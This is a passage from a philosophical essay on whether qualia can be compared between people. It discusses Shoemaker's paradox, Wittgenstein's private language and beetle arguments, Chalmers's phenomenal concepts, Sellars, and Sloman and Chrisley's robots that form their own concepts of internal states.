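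The argument shows that this test fails, but it leaves open whether there is anything to test. A believer in hidden inversion can say that one position of the plug does preserve Ann's qualia, although nobody can tell which. A defender of the Frege–Schlick view can reply by asking what preserving them would consist in. The cable carries signals that cause activity in Ben's brain. Whatever he then experiences is his own, and its relations are to the rest of his experiences. This reply is close to Frege's remark about moving an impression between minds, and it has force against anyone who imagines qualia travelling down the wire. It has less force against someone who identifies qualia with physical states, because she can say that a faithful cable is one that puts Ben's visual system into the same state as Ann's.

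### Shoemaker's physical standard

Shoemaker's defence of comparisons between people starts with those that the Frege–Schlick view allows. He argues that one person's qualia could invert overnight, as the first of the four steps from Wittgenstein's man to an inversion from birth suggests. If this happens to Ann but not to Ben, they cannot have had the same qualia both before and after the change.

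Stalnaker does not have to accept this last step. Before Ann's inversion, one pairing of her qualia with Ben's fits the words they use, and afterwards a different pairing does. This implies that something has changed in Ann, which everyone accepts, but not that either pairing was correct.

Shoemaker therefore needs a standard that applies to both people, and he uses the physical states that realise their qualia, which are the brain states that play the relevant roles. According to Ross, Shoemaker explains the similarities among a person's colour experiences by their effects on beliefs and behaviour, but identifies each particular colour feeling with a neurophysiological property. If Ann has a certain quale when her brain has one of these properties, then Ben has the same quale whenever his brain has that property. The explanatory gap matters little here, because if the quale is the neurophysiological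 property, two people can share it even if no one can explain why it feels as it does.

A more serious difficulty, which Speaks calls Shoemaker's paradox, arises from using different standards for one person and for two. Comparisons between people depend on physical realisers, while comparisons within one person depend on what he can discriminate. Robots with the codes from the double swap can show how these standards conflict. Robot A stores 17 for a tomato and robot B stores 42. A third robot, C, has A's codes on Monday. Overnight an engineer performs the whole double swap on C, including its memory, so on Tuesday C has B's codes. C compares Tuesday's tomato with its record of Monday's and finds no difference. Write q for the quale that each robot has on seeing a tomato:

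- q(A) = q(C on Monday), because they have the same realiser
- q(C on Monday) = q(C on Tuesday), because C can detect no difference
- q(C on Tuesday) = q(B), because they have the same realiser
- q(A) ≠ q(B), because they have different realisers

The three equations imply that A and B have the same quale, which contradicts the last line.

Stalnaker takes the paradox to support the Frege–Schlick view, which keeps the comparison of C with itself but drops the comparisons between robots. Chalmers would instead deny that a different realiser brings a different quale, and say that all the robots have the same one. Anyone who identifies qualia with realisers can say that C's quale changed overnight without C being able to notice, and so accept a case like Chalmers's dancing qualia. Each solution has drawbacks, and the paradox favours Stalnaker's only if giving up all comparisons between agents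 is less objectionable than the alternatives, which many philosophers would deny. Lycan (2007), in *Stalnaker on zombies*, agrees with Shoemaker on this question but leaves Shoemaker to defend the position.

### Block's case within one life

Block's *Wittgenstein and Qualia* also discusses Stalnaker's defence of the Frege–Schlick view, and the paper's surgery story shows that this view does little to protect functionalism. If, after the amnesia, you function exactly as you did before the operation but your qualia are inverted, functionalism is false. This argument involves only one person, so it does not need the step from one person to two that the Frege–Schlick view blocks.

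Stalnaker could object that the amnesia matters more than Block supposes. If comparisons within a life make sense because memory and discrimination connect the experiences, then losing the memory may remove what made a comparison meaningful. The patient with amnesia would be related to his earlier self much as he is to a stranger. This would protect functionalism, but everyone forgets most of the colours he has seen, and it is hard to believe that asking whether a forgotten sunset looked like today's is meaningless. Stalnaker could reply that a chain of overlapping memories is enough to connect the two sunsets, but Block's patient also has such a chain until he loses his memory.

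### Two agents with one blueprint

The plug in the brainstorm machine has no obviously correct position partly because no two human brains are wired exactly alike. Two robots built from the same blueprint are wired alike, so an engineer can connect each wire in one to the corresponding wire in the other without asking either robot what it sees. If the robots are exact copies and one looks at a tomato, the receiving robot enters the state it would be in if it were looking at the tomato itself, and it says "red". If someone reverses the plug, the receiving robot says "green", and the engineer can tell from the blueprint that the plug is in the wrong way. A physicalist can accept this as a test of qualia, but a dualist who believes in physically identical twins with inverted qualia cannot, because such twins would pass it.

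A shared blueprint does not settle how to compare the qualia of two agents whose codes differ. After the double swap, a cable that connects B to A wire by wire makes A call a tomato green, but one that matches the robots' states by role turns 42 into 17, and A says "red". The philosophers Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley deny that qualia can be compared between agents, and they base this on robots that form concepts of their states separately. In these cases it is reasonable to suspect that no fact determines which way of matching the states is right for comparing qualia. For exact copies, both ways give the same answer, so one could hold that comparisons are determinate for exact copies and indeterminate for some other pairs. This is a weaker claim than the Frege–Schlick view.

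Defenders of the full view have to explain why two copies in the same internal state do not thereby have the same quale. The natural answer is that the shared state lets us compare codes, circuits and roles, and that "the same quale" either repeats this comparison or adds nothing. But then it is unclear what "the same quale" adds when robot A compares today's tomato with yesterday's. It may add a link through memory, since A's own earlier experience produced the record of yesterday's tomato. Suppose, however, that A and B are exact copies with removable memory chips, and an engineer swaps the chips. The chips are identical, so each robot's physical state is unchanged. A now compares today's tomato with a record that B made yesterday, and finds that they match. If the comparison with A's own record was a comparison of qualia, it is hard to see why this one is not.

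Stalnaker's two analogies also give different results for exact copies. Even if two unconnected universes are exactly alike, it still makes no sense to ask whether a star in one is in the same place as a star in the other. The result for utility is less clear. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if two people are alike in every relevant observable respect, it is unwarranted to suppose that one of them gets more satisfaction than the other from the same thing. He used this principle to defend comparing utility between people. Economists who think that utility merely represents preferences will reject his conclusion, but it is attractive to anyone who thinks that satisfaction is something a person feels, and a quale is by definition how an experience feels.

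Physicalists have a particular reason to be wary of the Frege–Schlick view. The principle that physical duplicates must be mentally alike already involves comparing qualia between agents, if qualia are mental properties. Stalnaker can restate the principle to require only that the relations among one duplicate's experiences match those among the other's. The restated principle implies neither that an exact copy of A has A's quale of red nor that it lacks it.

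## How a private concept can seem to have a public meaning

Philosophers disagree about whether qualia can be compared between people, but nearly everyone seems to understand the suggestion that your red might be my green. Children learn the word "red" from tomatoes, fire engines and other things that everybody can see, and the adults who correct them never examine the children's experiences. If those experiences played no part in the lesson, it is not obvious how anyone can later use the word to ask about them.

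One answer is that each person gives the word "red" a second meaning by attending to his own experience of red things. The best-known objection is the private language argument.

### A diary with one word in it

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asks whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so that nobody else could understand it. A diary in cipher would not count, because somebody could break the cipher. Ordinary talk about pain does not count either. When a child hurts himself and cries, adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying, so the word "pain" is connected from the start with behaviour that other people recognise. *Five Private Language Arguments* (Law, 2007) describes Wittgenstein's target as the idea that any expression could name something necessarily private.

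In §258 a diarist wants to record a sensation that keeps coming back, and he writes the sign "S" on every day he has it. We can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. The diarist cannot express a definition of "S", because a definition that others could follow would make the sign public.
2. He therefore concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, as if he were pointing to it inwardly.
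3. This ceremony gives "S" a meaning only if it settles which later uses of the sign are correct.
4. Some days later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If "S" now means whatever sensation he is having, the entry cannot be wrong, and so it records nothing.
5. If "S" means the sensation he named earlier, the new one must be of the same kind. But all he has to go on is that it seems the same to him.
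6. Whatever seems right to him will therefore count as right, which means that there is no such thing as being right, and "S" has no meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* gives the reasoning behind the fourth step. An assertion's meaning must come from something other than what makes it true. If the diarist has to consult his present sensation to know what "S" means, he cannot also use "S" to state a fact about that sensation.

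Commentators disagree most about the fifth step. Many took it to be about unreliable memory, and critics objected that memory is no more reliable when people use public words. Defenders answered that other people can correct a mistake about a public object. Anthony Kenny pointed out that both sides had missed that the diarist must remember what "S" means, not how to apply it without error. Kenny thought the diarist doesn't know what "S" means if he could misremember its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is still ordinary doubt about memory, and that people can know things they could have been wrong about.

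The step is more convincing if it does not depend on memory. Any two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others. Today's itch may resemble yesterday's in strength but not in place, and concentrating on yesterday's does not settle which likenesses matter. Wittgenstein says that naming requires a great deal of "stage-setting" in the language. Someone who names a pain already has the word "pain", which shows what kind of name the new one is. The diarist has no such word, and he is not even entitled to call S a sensation, because "sensation" is a word of the common language.

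A believer in qualia will answer that the sensation itself determines whether a later sensation is of the same kind. The argument is meant to refute this idea, but it has little force against anyone who finds the idea obvious.

Commentators also disagree more radically about what the passages show. In 1982 Saul Kripke suggested that they raise a sceptical problem about meaning anything by any word, public or private, in which case they threaten talk about qualia no more than any other talk. Others ask whether Wittgenstein meant that a private language is impossible or that the phrase "private language" has no clear sense, and a few doubt that the passages contain a single argument. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that the argument of §258 cannot be cogent, and thinks that contingently private languages reinforce this conclusion. Such languages are awkward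 for the argument because a castaway who names a sensation has nobody to correct him, even if a visitor could in principle learn his word. An argument that relied on the absence of correction would therefore rule out his word as well.

The argument does not challenge the ordinary use of "my red". Someone who talks about his red usually means the way tomatoes look to him, and words like "colour" and "shade" show what kind of thing he is talking about. The argument applies only if he gives up these connections to tomatoes and colour words and insists that "my red" simply names *this*.

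### The beetle, and one part of mankind

In §293 Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something called a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at his own. People might have different things in their boxes, the things might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If the word "beetle" still had a use in their language, it would not name the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

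The robots in the double swap have different codes for a tomato. This difference doesn't affect what "red" means in their conversation, but the codes exist and an engineer can read them. So something that cancels out of a word's public meaning may still exist, and may still vary from one speaker to another.

Wittgenstein concludes only that if sensation words worked as names for private objects, the objects would be irrelevant to the words. He thinks sensation words work in some other way, and he denies that sensations are therefore nothing. A few remarks later, he describes a sensation as "not a something, but not a nothing either".

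Wittgenstein's meaning in §272 of *Philosophical Investigations* is harder to determine. He writes that it would be possible to assume, though nobody could verify it, that "one section of mankind had one sensation of red and another section another". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the remark alongside the logical positivists' objection to inversion. On its own, the remark could even be read as accepting that inversion is possible, but Wittgenstein has just said what is supposed to be essential to private experience, so he may only be working out what someone who believes in such experience would have to allow.

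The remarks that follow support this second reading. Wittgenstein asks whether "red" means something known to everyone and also, for each person, something known only to him. He compares the feeling that it does to casting a sidelong glance at one's own sensation while saying the word. The glance doesn't help the listener understand the word, but it could explain why the speaker feels that a shared word also has a meaning of his own.

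### Three concepts of red

Chalmers believes that there is such a private meaning and tries to say exactly what it is. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, assumes that qualia exist and that no physical or functional description expresses what we mean when we think about them. He then distinguishes several concepts that a person could use to think about the quality of an experience of red. Three of them matter most here:

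- The community concept picks out the quality that standard examples of red things typically cause in normal members of my community.
- The individual concept picks out the quality that such things typically cause in me.
- The pure concept picks out the quality as the quality it is, without mentioning tomatoes or anyone who sees them.

His argument for the pure concept uses Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Before she leaves, Mary can think about the quality that tomatoes cause in other people, and about the one they would cause in her. When she sees a tomato, she learns which quality this is. Since she didn't know this before, she must be thinking of the quality in a new way.

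The new concept also differs from the one she would express as "this quality", because that phrase picks out whatever she is attending to. Chalmers compares her with Jack, whose friend Jill promises to show him her favourite shape and then shows him a circle. Jack can think "her favourite shape is this one", but the thought that her favourite shape is a circle is a further thought.

Now take two functional duplicates with inverted qualia. Let R be the quality that most people experience when they see tomatoes, and G the quality they experience when they see leaves. Ruth is like most people, but her twin Greta experiences G when she sees tomatoes and R when she sees leaves. Neither knows about the inversion, and they use all their words in the same way. The table shows whether three sentences are true when "red" expresses each concept. In the last column, each twin has decided to use "red"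 for her own pure concept of the quality she experiences when she sees tomatoes.

| Sentence | Community concept | Individual concept | Pure concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am having a red experience" (looking at a tomato) | Ruth: true; Greta: false | Both true | Both true |
| "Tomatoes give most people red experiences" | Both true | Ruth: true; Greta: false | Ruth: true; Greta: false |
| "Tomatoes give you red experiences" (to the other twin) | Ruth: false; Greta: true | Both false | Both false |

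If "red" has the community sense, the twins both use it to mean the same quality, R, but Greta is mistaken about her own experience. If it has the individual sense, Greta is right about her experience, but her word refers to G and Ruth's refers to R. Chalmers doesn't decide which sense the public word has. He notes that the question may matter in practice, since Martine Nida-Rümelin has argued from the genetics of colour blindness that a small fraction of people may really be inverted.

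The last two columns contain the same truth-values, but the concepts are different. In the individual sense, tomatoes typically give Greta red experiences almost by definition, whereas in the pure sense she could only discover this by seeing a tomato.

The community concept also requires a typical quality. If half of mankind had R on seeing tomatoes and the other half had G, as §272 allows, no single quality would be the one that tomatoes cause in normal people, and the first column would have no definite entries.

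Suppose instead that Greta lives in a separate community where everyone is inverted as she is. Her community concept then picks out G, and the first two sentences are true for both twins in all three senses. Chalmers's Inverted Mary is in this situation. She is physically identical to Mary, lives in matching surroundings and leaves her own black-and-white room on the same day. The two say the same words and both speak truly, but Mary has learned that tomatoes cause R, while Inverted Mary has learned that they cause G.

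The case resembles Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth refer to different liquids when they say "water", but neither needs to know what his liquid is made of. If each found out, they would stop being duplicates, because they would say and do different things. Mary and Inverted Mary, however, each know exactly which quality they are thinking about and remain duplicates. Chalmers concludes that if physical facts don't determine an agent's qualia, they don't determine everything the agent believes either.

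This is the clearest account of how two agents could agree in everything they say and differ in thought. However, as with the twins who altered colours in imagination, the difference between R and G cannot affect anything Ruth and Greta say, even about their private concepts. So pure concepts may explain how the twins' thoughts differ, but not why the twins say that their thoughts might differ. The explanation for that must involve something the twins have in common.

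### Chalmers's answer to the diary

Wittgenstein seems to forbid pure concepts, and Chalmers accepts that a language for them would be private in one sense. Mary could invent a word for her pure concept, but other people could use it only to mean "the quality Mary has in mind". Public words for experiences always pick them out through something else, such as their usual causes or the behaviour that goes with them. Chalmers makes a possible exception for similarity and difference between experiences, which people may be able to talk about directly.

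On his account, Mary forms the concept by attending to the quality, which becomes part of the concept and fixes what it applies to. Such a concept lasts only as long as the experience. Afterwards she may keep a more permanent one, usually of a less specific quality, because people find it hard to hold an exact shade in mind.

When someone forms a concept of a quality from an experience she is having, her belief that the experience has that quality cannot be false, because the experience supplies the concept. Her belief therefore seems like the entry in Wittgenstein's private diary, which cannot be wrong and so records nothing. Chalmers replies that she can use the same concept in beliefs that can be false, such as the belief that her sister is having an experience of this kind now. She can even be wrong about her own experience, if she forms the concept from the left half of her visual field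 and misapplies it to the right. He thinks this is enough for having a concept, and that Wittgenstein's defenders are wrong to also require her to recognise the quality correctly later.

The reply answers the fourth step of the argument better than it answers the worry about which likenesses matter. Chalmers says that the thinking behind an act of attention helps to determine which concept it produces. Two people looking at the same patch might form the concept of one exact shade or of a broader red. But this thinking is a kind of stage-setting, and Mary learned about shades and colours from other people's books. Her concept is therefore much less private than "S", whose owner had no public concepts to build on. The only part still private is which quality she has singled out, and here Chalmers has to assume that a quality can determine by itself what else would count as having it.

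### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

Concepts like those Mary supposedly gains when she leaves her room are usually called phenomenal concepts. According to Papineau, philosophers who believe in them disagree about what they are. Some compare them to the ability to recognise something, others to words like "this", and others, like Chalmers, treat them as a separate kind of concept. Papineau himself compares them to quotation. On his account, a person thinks about an experience by having it or re-creating it in imagination, much as one can mention a word by putting it in quotation marks.

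In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) denies that any concept normally requires its owner to have had the experience it is about. Michael Tye, who had earlier defended phenomenal concepts, rejected them in the same year. Ball starts with ordinary concepts. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, yet he could believe that there were elms in the park. Tyler Burge described a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he accepts that he was wrong and doesn't protest that he was using the word in another sense. He had the concept all along, because he deferred to other speakers about what the word applied to.

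Ball thinks that Mary has our concept of the experience of red before she leaves the room, in the same way. He gives three reasons:

- In the room she says, "I don't know what it's like to see red," and afterwards she says that she does know. The second statement contradicts the first only if both contain the same concept. She can also say that she used to wonder what it was like to see red and now she knows.
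- Mary and people with normal histories can agree that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet. If she lacked their concept, they would need a second one to share this belief with her, but people are not aware of having two sets of thoughts about red.
- If she gained a new concept on leaving, she would gain a vast number of dull beliefs with it, such as that what it is like to see red is not a number. It is hard to believe that this would come as news to her.

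Inverted qualia might seem to show that public words cannot express private concepts. Block asked readers to imagine inversion so common that the vast majority of people did not share any one arrangement of colours. In that case, if two people disagreed about which quality was "looking red", neither could win the argument, and they could not each be right in their own sense, because "red" is a public word. Ball answers that anyone who can think about the quality can invent a word for it, and that others can then learn the word and defer to its inventor about its use.

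Suppose that Ruth names the quality tomatoes give her "Q", and Greta learns the word from her. When Greta says that tomatoes give Ruth Q, she is right. Greta can still wonder whether she has ever had Q herself, because although she has it whenever she looks at a leaf, she can't find this out by looking at leaves. Ruth's word therefore has a public reference, but only Ruth can apply it by attending to an experience. Ball and Chalmers can agree on this description and still disagree about whether Greta has Ruth's concept or only a way of referring to what Ruth has in mind.

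Defenders of phenomenal concepts say that Mary has the concept in her room "merely deferentially" and does not fully possess it until she sees red. Ball replies with Lonely Mary, who has worked out the science of colour by herself. She could decide to use a word for what it is like to be in a certain brain state she has never been in, and she has nobody to defer to. He also asks why only partly possessing a concept should prevent Mary from learning something. The man with the aching thigh only partly understands the concept of arthritis, but he can still learn from his doctor that it is a disease of the joints.

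In *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, Alter grants that relations to other speakers can supply concepts of colour experience. But he argues that this requires only minor changes in what philosophers say about Mary, appealing to the difference between having a concept and mastering it. In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, Ball replies that this appeal fails, and that the general nature of mastery suggests no similar appeal could succeed.

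Ball makes a strong case about the words "what it's like to see red", but a weaker one against pure concepts, because Chalmers already holds that public words pick out experiences through their causes. Mary could keep her old concept, which would explain why her two statements contradict each other, and also gain a pure one. Ball would object that nobody notices having both, but people often move between two ways of thinking about a thing without noticing. And if Papineau is right that an experience, real or imagined, is part of the pure concept, Mary could not acquire it by deferring to other speakers.

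### The man who sold neckties

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars starts with the words people share, whereas most accounts start with how things look to a person and ask how he arrives at shared words. Sellars imagines John, who works in a necktie shop and has never seen an electric lamp until someone installs one there. Under the lamp, John calls a tie green, but when a friend takes him outside, he can see that it is blue. He gradually learns to say, under the lamp, that the tie *looks* green.

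According to Sellars, when John says this he reports that he is inclined to call the tie green, without claiming that it is. He does not describe an inner object that really is green. Nobody could understand "looks green" without first understanding "is green". On this account, Ruth and Greta both speak truly when they say that a tomato looks red, whatever qualia they have, because both are inclined to call it red.

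This seems to leave out the experience, and Sellars adds a second story to account for it. In the story, our imaginary ancestors talk only about public things until a man called Jones proposes that the same kind of state occurs in someone whether he sees a red triangle or only seems to see one. Jones calls these states impressions and models them on the objects that usually cause them, so that impressions resemble and differ from one another as the colours and shapes of those objects do. He then trains his neighbours to report their own impressions, and they soon do so without inferring them from the theory.

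Each of Jones's neighbours can now report his own impressions in a way that nobody else can, using a concept he learned from a public theory. This explains how a concept that seems to come from introspection could have a public meaning. An opponent might say that "looks red" has another sense, which describes the look itself without comparing it to red things. Chalmers finds this sense in the work of Roderick Chisholm and takes it to express a pure concept. A follower of Sellars can accept that people make such reports without thinking of tomatoes, and still hold that they could not have understood the reports if they had never learned about red things.

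The story of Jones leaves it unclear whether inverted twins have the same impressions. "An impression of red" could mean any state with the right place in the pattern of resemblances, in which case Ruth and Greta both have one, or it could mean the particular state in that place, which may differ between them. This parallels Rapaport's distinction between role and filler.

### Two robots that agree

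Suppose that robots A and B have the same design, learned their colour words from the same tomatoes and leaves, and each say to the other, "Perhaps your red is my green." Let a(red) be the quale that A has when it sees red things, b(red) the quale that B has when it sees them, and likewise for green. Then A is suggesting that b(red) = a(green), and B is suggesting that a(red) = b(green).

If red and green have changed places, both suggestions are right. But suppose that three colours have rotated, so that b(red) = a(green), b(green) = a(blue) and b(blue) = a(red). Then A is right and B is wrong. The robots agree on a sentence, but each means itself by "my", so they are suggesting slightly different things.

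Chalmers can explain why the robots understand each other. The sentence makes sense if "your red" and "my green" express individual concepts, which each robot can apply to the other. In the community sense, it would mean that the normal experience of red is the normal experience of green. Suppose A has R on seeing red things and G on seeing green ones, and B has the reverse. Then A's thought, in pure concepts, is that red things give B the quality G, and B's is that red things give A the quality R. These thoughts are different, and both are true. However, Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same qualia implies that robots related by the double swap are not inverted, so he must regard their suggestion as intelligible but false.

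If Ball is right, the robots can understand the sentence even if their experiences don't differ, and even if they have never experienced red or green. A third robot with a black-and-white camera could learn the concepts from the other two and join the conversation. This makes the sentence's meaning public but leaves open whether the sentence is true.

A follower of Wittgenstein would ask what the robots use the sentence for. If an engineer tells them that one has 17 where the other has 42, they can use it to report that their codes are reversed, and anybody can check the report. If they reply that they meant something else, they have to explain what would make the sentence true, and they can't do that by attending inwardly to "this". On the Frege–Schlick view, too, there is nothing else for the sentence to describe.

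On Sellars's view, the robots are talking about the states that a theory like Jones's would attribute to them. If the theory identifies those states by their place in the pattern of resemblances, the robots' reds are still alike after the double swap, and the suggestion is false. If it identifies them by what occupies that place, the engineer's reading of 17 and 42 could be evidence that the suggestion is true.

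## Robots of one design that form concepts of their own states

In their conversations, robots A and B used colour words they had taken from people. *Virtual Machines and Consciousness*, which Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley published in 2003, describes robots that also form their own concepts for what goes on inside them. Such a robot would come to think of its experiences as private and impossible to describe, much as many philosophers do. It might then wonder whether another robot of the same design has the same experiences. Sloman and Chrisley argue that this question is incoherent, although it would seem sensible to the robot.

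### A robot that can inspect its own seeing

A virtual machine is a software system, such as an operating system or a web browser, running on hardware. In Sloman and Chrisley's virtual machine functionalism, an agent can be in many states at once, and one state can be part of another. Putnam's machine table gave an agent only one overall state at a time.

Sloman, in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, describes a design with three layers:

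- The reactive layer responds to what the agent senses now, both inside and outside itself, but cannot represent situations that it is not sensing. An insect that either fights or flees may need nothing more.
- The deliberative layer constructs possible sequences of actions and compares them before the agent acts.
- The meta-management layer monitors what is going on in the agent and can intervene, for example by abandoning a plan or shifting attention.

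Some self-monitoring is trivial. A program that checks whether two registers hold the same value gets information about its own state, but loses that information as soon as it has made its choice. Meta-management needs lasting records and general descriptions, such as that the present problem is harder than the last one. It can't monitor everything, because it would then have to monitor its own monitoring, and so on without end.

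This also applies to perception, which has several stages. Everyone who understands speech processes sounds, words and grammar, but only expert linguists become aware of all the stages.

Sloman and Chrisley illustrate the value of such access with a table seen from changing angles. Suppose a robot's camera views a square table from far away. From directly above, each corner measures 90° in the image. If the camera moves down until it looks along the table's diagonal from 30° above the horizontal, the nearest corner measures about 127°. An early stage of the robot's vision registers the changing angles, and a later stage identifies the table as a square that keeps its shape. If the meta-management layer can inspect both stages, the robot can notice that something changes while the table does not. It then has a use for the idea of an appearance, and might say that the table *looks* different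 from here.

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who defends functionalism, thinks introspection reveals only features of the thing experienced, including its relation to the viewer, and never features of the experience itself. This account fits the table quite well, since any camera in the same place would record the angle of 127°. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, give examples that it fits less well. Someone reading a screen can notice that the region of sharp detail moves with her gaze, and if she moves her lower eyelid with a finger while looking at a tree, she is aware of motion. She doesn't take the sharp region to be a feature of the screen or the motion to be a feature of the tree. Chrisley and Sloman don't claim that these examples refute Harman, but the examples make it reasonable to suppose that an agent could attend to its own perceptual states.

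In a virtual machine with many simultaneous states, an agent can inspect an experience while still having it. Chrisley and Sloman add that even if the experience ended as soon as the inspection began, inspecting a past experience would be no stranger than seeing a star that no longer exists.

### Concepts formed by the agent itself

Sloman and Chrisley use the term "architecture-based concepts" for concepts that theorists define from outside, by what can happen in a system with a given design. Deadlock is an example from computing. Two programs are deadlocked when each is waiting for the other to release something it needs, and which kinds of deadlock can occur depends on the design of the operating system. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argued that our ordinary concepts of mind also depend on assumptions about architecture, though we usually don't notice this.

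An agent's own mechanisms form its architecture-driven concepts. Sloman and Chrisley imagine a robot with a self-organising classifier, which receives signals from monitors inside the robot and groups similar signals without being told what the groups should be. The robot uses each group as a concept of one kind of internal state. Each concept has meaning for the robot only through its relations to the others, and the whole set comes from the history of that one classifier. On this account, the general concept of qualia is architecture-based, but an agent's concepts of its own particular qualia are architecture-driven.

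Sloman and Chrisley say that these concepts have causal indexicality, the philosopher John Campbell's term for when a concept's content depends on its user's causal position. For example, what counts as "within reach" depends on where the speaker is and how long her arms are. Similarly, the robot's concepts depend on which signals reach its own monitors.

### Two robots sort their colours

A small example shows how two robots with one design can form different concepts. In both A and B, an intermediate stage of vision now produces a signal between 0 and 10. A ripe tomato produces 2, a lemon 6 and a leaf 9. Each robot has a classifier with two units, which work as follows:

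1. Unit 1 takes the first signal as its standard.
2. Unit 2 takes as its standard the first signal that differs from unit 1's by more than 3.
3. Each later signal activates the unit with the nearer standard, and that unit's standard becomes the average of all the signals it has received.

Suppose that A's first five signals are 2, 9, 1, 8 and 3, and B's are 8, 4, 9, 3 and 10. If the classifiers then stop learning, they sort colours like this:

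| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of unit 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Standard of unit 2 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Boundary between the units | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| A tomato (2) activates | unit 1 | unit 2 |
| A lemon (6) activates | unit 2 | unit 2 |
| A leaf (9) activates | unit 2 | unit 1 |

A groups lemons with leaves, and B groups them with tomatoes. Both robots have learned the public colour words, so they agree about what is red. But when A looks at a tomato, it can also think "I am having an experience of kind C_A", where C_A is its concept for the states that activate its unit 1. B can think "I am having an experience of kind C_B", where C_B is its concept for the states that activate its unit 2.

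Now A asks B, "Is your red the same as mine?" A expects an answer because it can sensibly ask whether B's camera is the same as its own, and the question about red has the same grammar. A also knows that B has internal states. It has applied C_A to many of its own states without difficulty, so it has no reason to suspect that it can't apply the concept to B's.

Sloman and Chrisley distinguish two questions that A might ask about B. A can ask whether B has an experience that falls under B's counterpart of C_A. If counterparts are the concepts that each robot applies when it sees tomatoes, the answer is yes. But A cannot coherently ask whether B has an experience of kind C_A, because A's classifier developed C_A to sort the states that reach A's monitors, and B's states do not reach them. Nothing outside A gives C_A a further meaning in the way that tomatoes give a meaning to "red".

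Sloman and Chrisley compare the incoherent question to asking whether two places are the same when they belong to frames of reference moving relative to each other. A passenger on a moving train may put her cup back in the same place on the table, but relative to the track it is now somewhere else. There is no further fact about whether the cup is really in the same place. Stalnaker denied that there are such hidden facts about qualia because of what he took qualia to be, whereas Sloman and Chrisley start from how agents form concepts of them.

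### What an engineer could compare

An engineer who can read all the numbers in both classifiers may still be unable to answer A's question. Chrisley and Sloman answer "yes and no" to whether two agents can be in the same virtual machine state, and so have the same qualia. The "yes" applies to the states, which are public and can occur in more than one agent. They may be hard to detect, like the states of a complex program when nobody has the right debugging tools, but they are not mysterious. The "no" applies to thoughts that use concepts like C_A, which one agent cannot share with another. Believers in private qualia are therefore right only about some ways of thinking about qualia.

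The engineer might still try to extend C_A to B's states. She could say that a state of B falls under C_A if it activates B's unit 1, because C_A is A's concept for unit 1. She could say that it does so if the same signal would activate unit 1 in A, which requires a signal below 5.25. Or she could say that it does so if it activates whichever unit B uses for tomatoes. The three rules give different answers:

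| Rule for extending C_A to B | B sees a tomato | B sees a lemon | B sees a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same unit number | no | no | yes |
| Same signal | yes | no | no |
| Same role | yes | yes | no |

All three rules match C_A for A's own states, so A's use of the concept gives the engineer no reason to prefer any of them. She already has all the information about the robots, so she cannot choose by learning more about them. This is good support for Sloman and Chrisley when the robots' histories differ.

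A theory of qualia might help her choose. Someone who identifies a quale with the state that the classifier receives would use the rule about signals. Harman would probably prefer the rule about roles. He thinks that understanding what another creature's experience is like means finding the experience of one's own that translates it, and he suggests that a translation could match experiences by their functions. Chrisley and Sloman reply that this won't satisfy people who think a quale is more than a function. Such people want a translation that uses the very same concept, and no two agents could have such a translation.

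Harman also thinks he can answer the question about inverted qualia. He argues that if a strawberry looks red to Alice and green to Fred, they must have different beliefs about its colour, so they do not function alike. Chrisley and Sloman object that this assumes its conclusion, since an opponent will describe two people with the same beliefs but different qualia. Their more basic disagreement with Harman is about whether the question always makes sense.

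The claim that A's sensors cannot classify B's states faces a difficulty. Because the robots have the same design, an engineer could move A's classifier to the matching sockets in B, where it would sort B's states. Sloman and Chrisley could answer that C_A has no meaning outside the setting in which it developed. But the setting also changes while the classifier stays in A. The boundary between A's units was 5.5 after two signals and 5.25 after five, so a signal of 5.4 would have activated unit 1 at the earlier time and unit 2 at the later one. If C_A survives that change, it is unclear why it could not survive a move to a robot in which everything else is the same.

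### Qualia that are not what they seem

Dennett argued that nothing has all the properties that philosophers ascribe to qualia, and concluded that there are no qualia. Chrisley and Sloman accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. They call their position revisionism because it revises beliefs about qualia without denying that qualia exist. Alchemists had many false beliefs about gold, but their word still referred to the metal that chemists now describe correctly. Chrisley and Sloman suggest that "qualia" likewise refers to whatever virtual machine states, or properties of them, cause people to use the word.

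They explain the difference by distinguishing illusions from hallucinations. In an illusion, someone perceives a real object but is wrong about what it is like, whereas in a hallucination there is no object. Revisionists think introspection is subject to illusion, while eliminativists like Dennett think it is more like hallucination. (Keith Frankish, who defends illusionism, calls revisionism "weak illusionism".) One advantage of revisionism is that it can answer the objection that only a conscious subject can suffer an illusion, since revisionists can agree that there is something it is like to be the subject and hold that she is mistaken about some features of her experience.

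What needs explaining, on this view, is why agents believe the wrong things about their qualia. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Architectural Requirements for Consciousness*, discuss four such beliefs and suggest how a useful design could lead to the first three:

- An agent may believe that it knows its own states directly because it has limited time and has to stop justifying its beliefs somewhere. It can stop at a belief that seems to need no further evidence.
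- It may believe that nobody else can know those states in the same way because it usually treats other agents' beliefs as evidence. To stop justifying its own belief, it needs a reason to ignore theirs.
- It may believe that its states have their qualities intrinsically because, if the qualities depended on relations to other things, it would seem to need evidence about those things as well.
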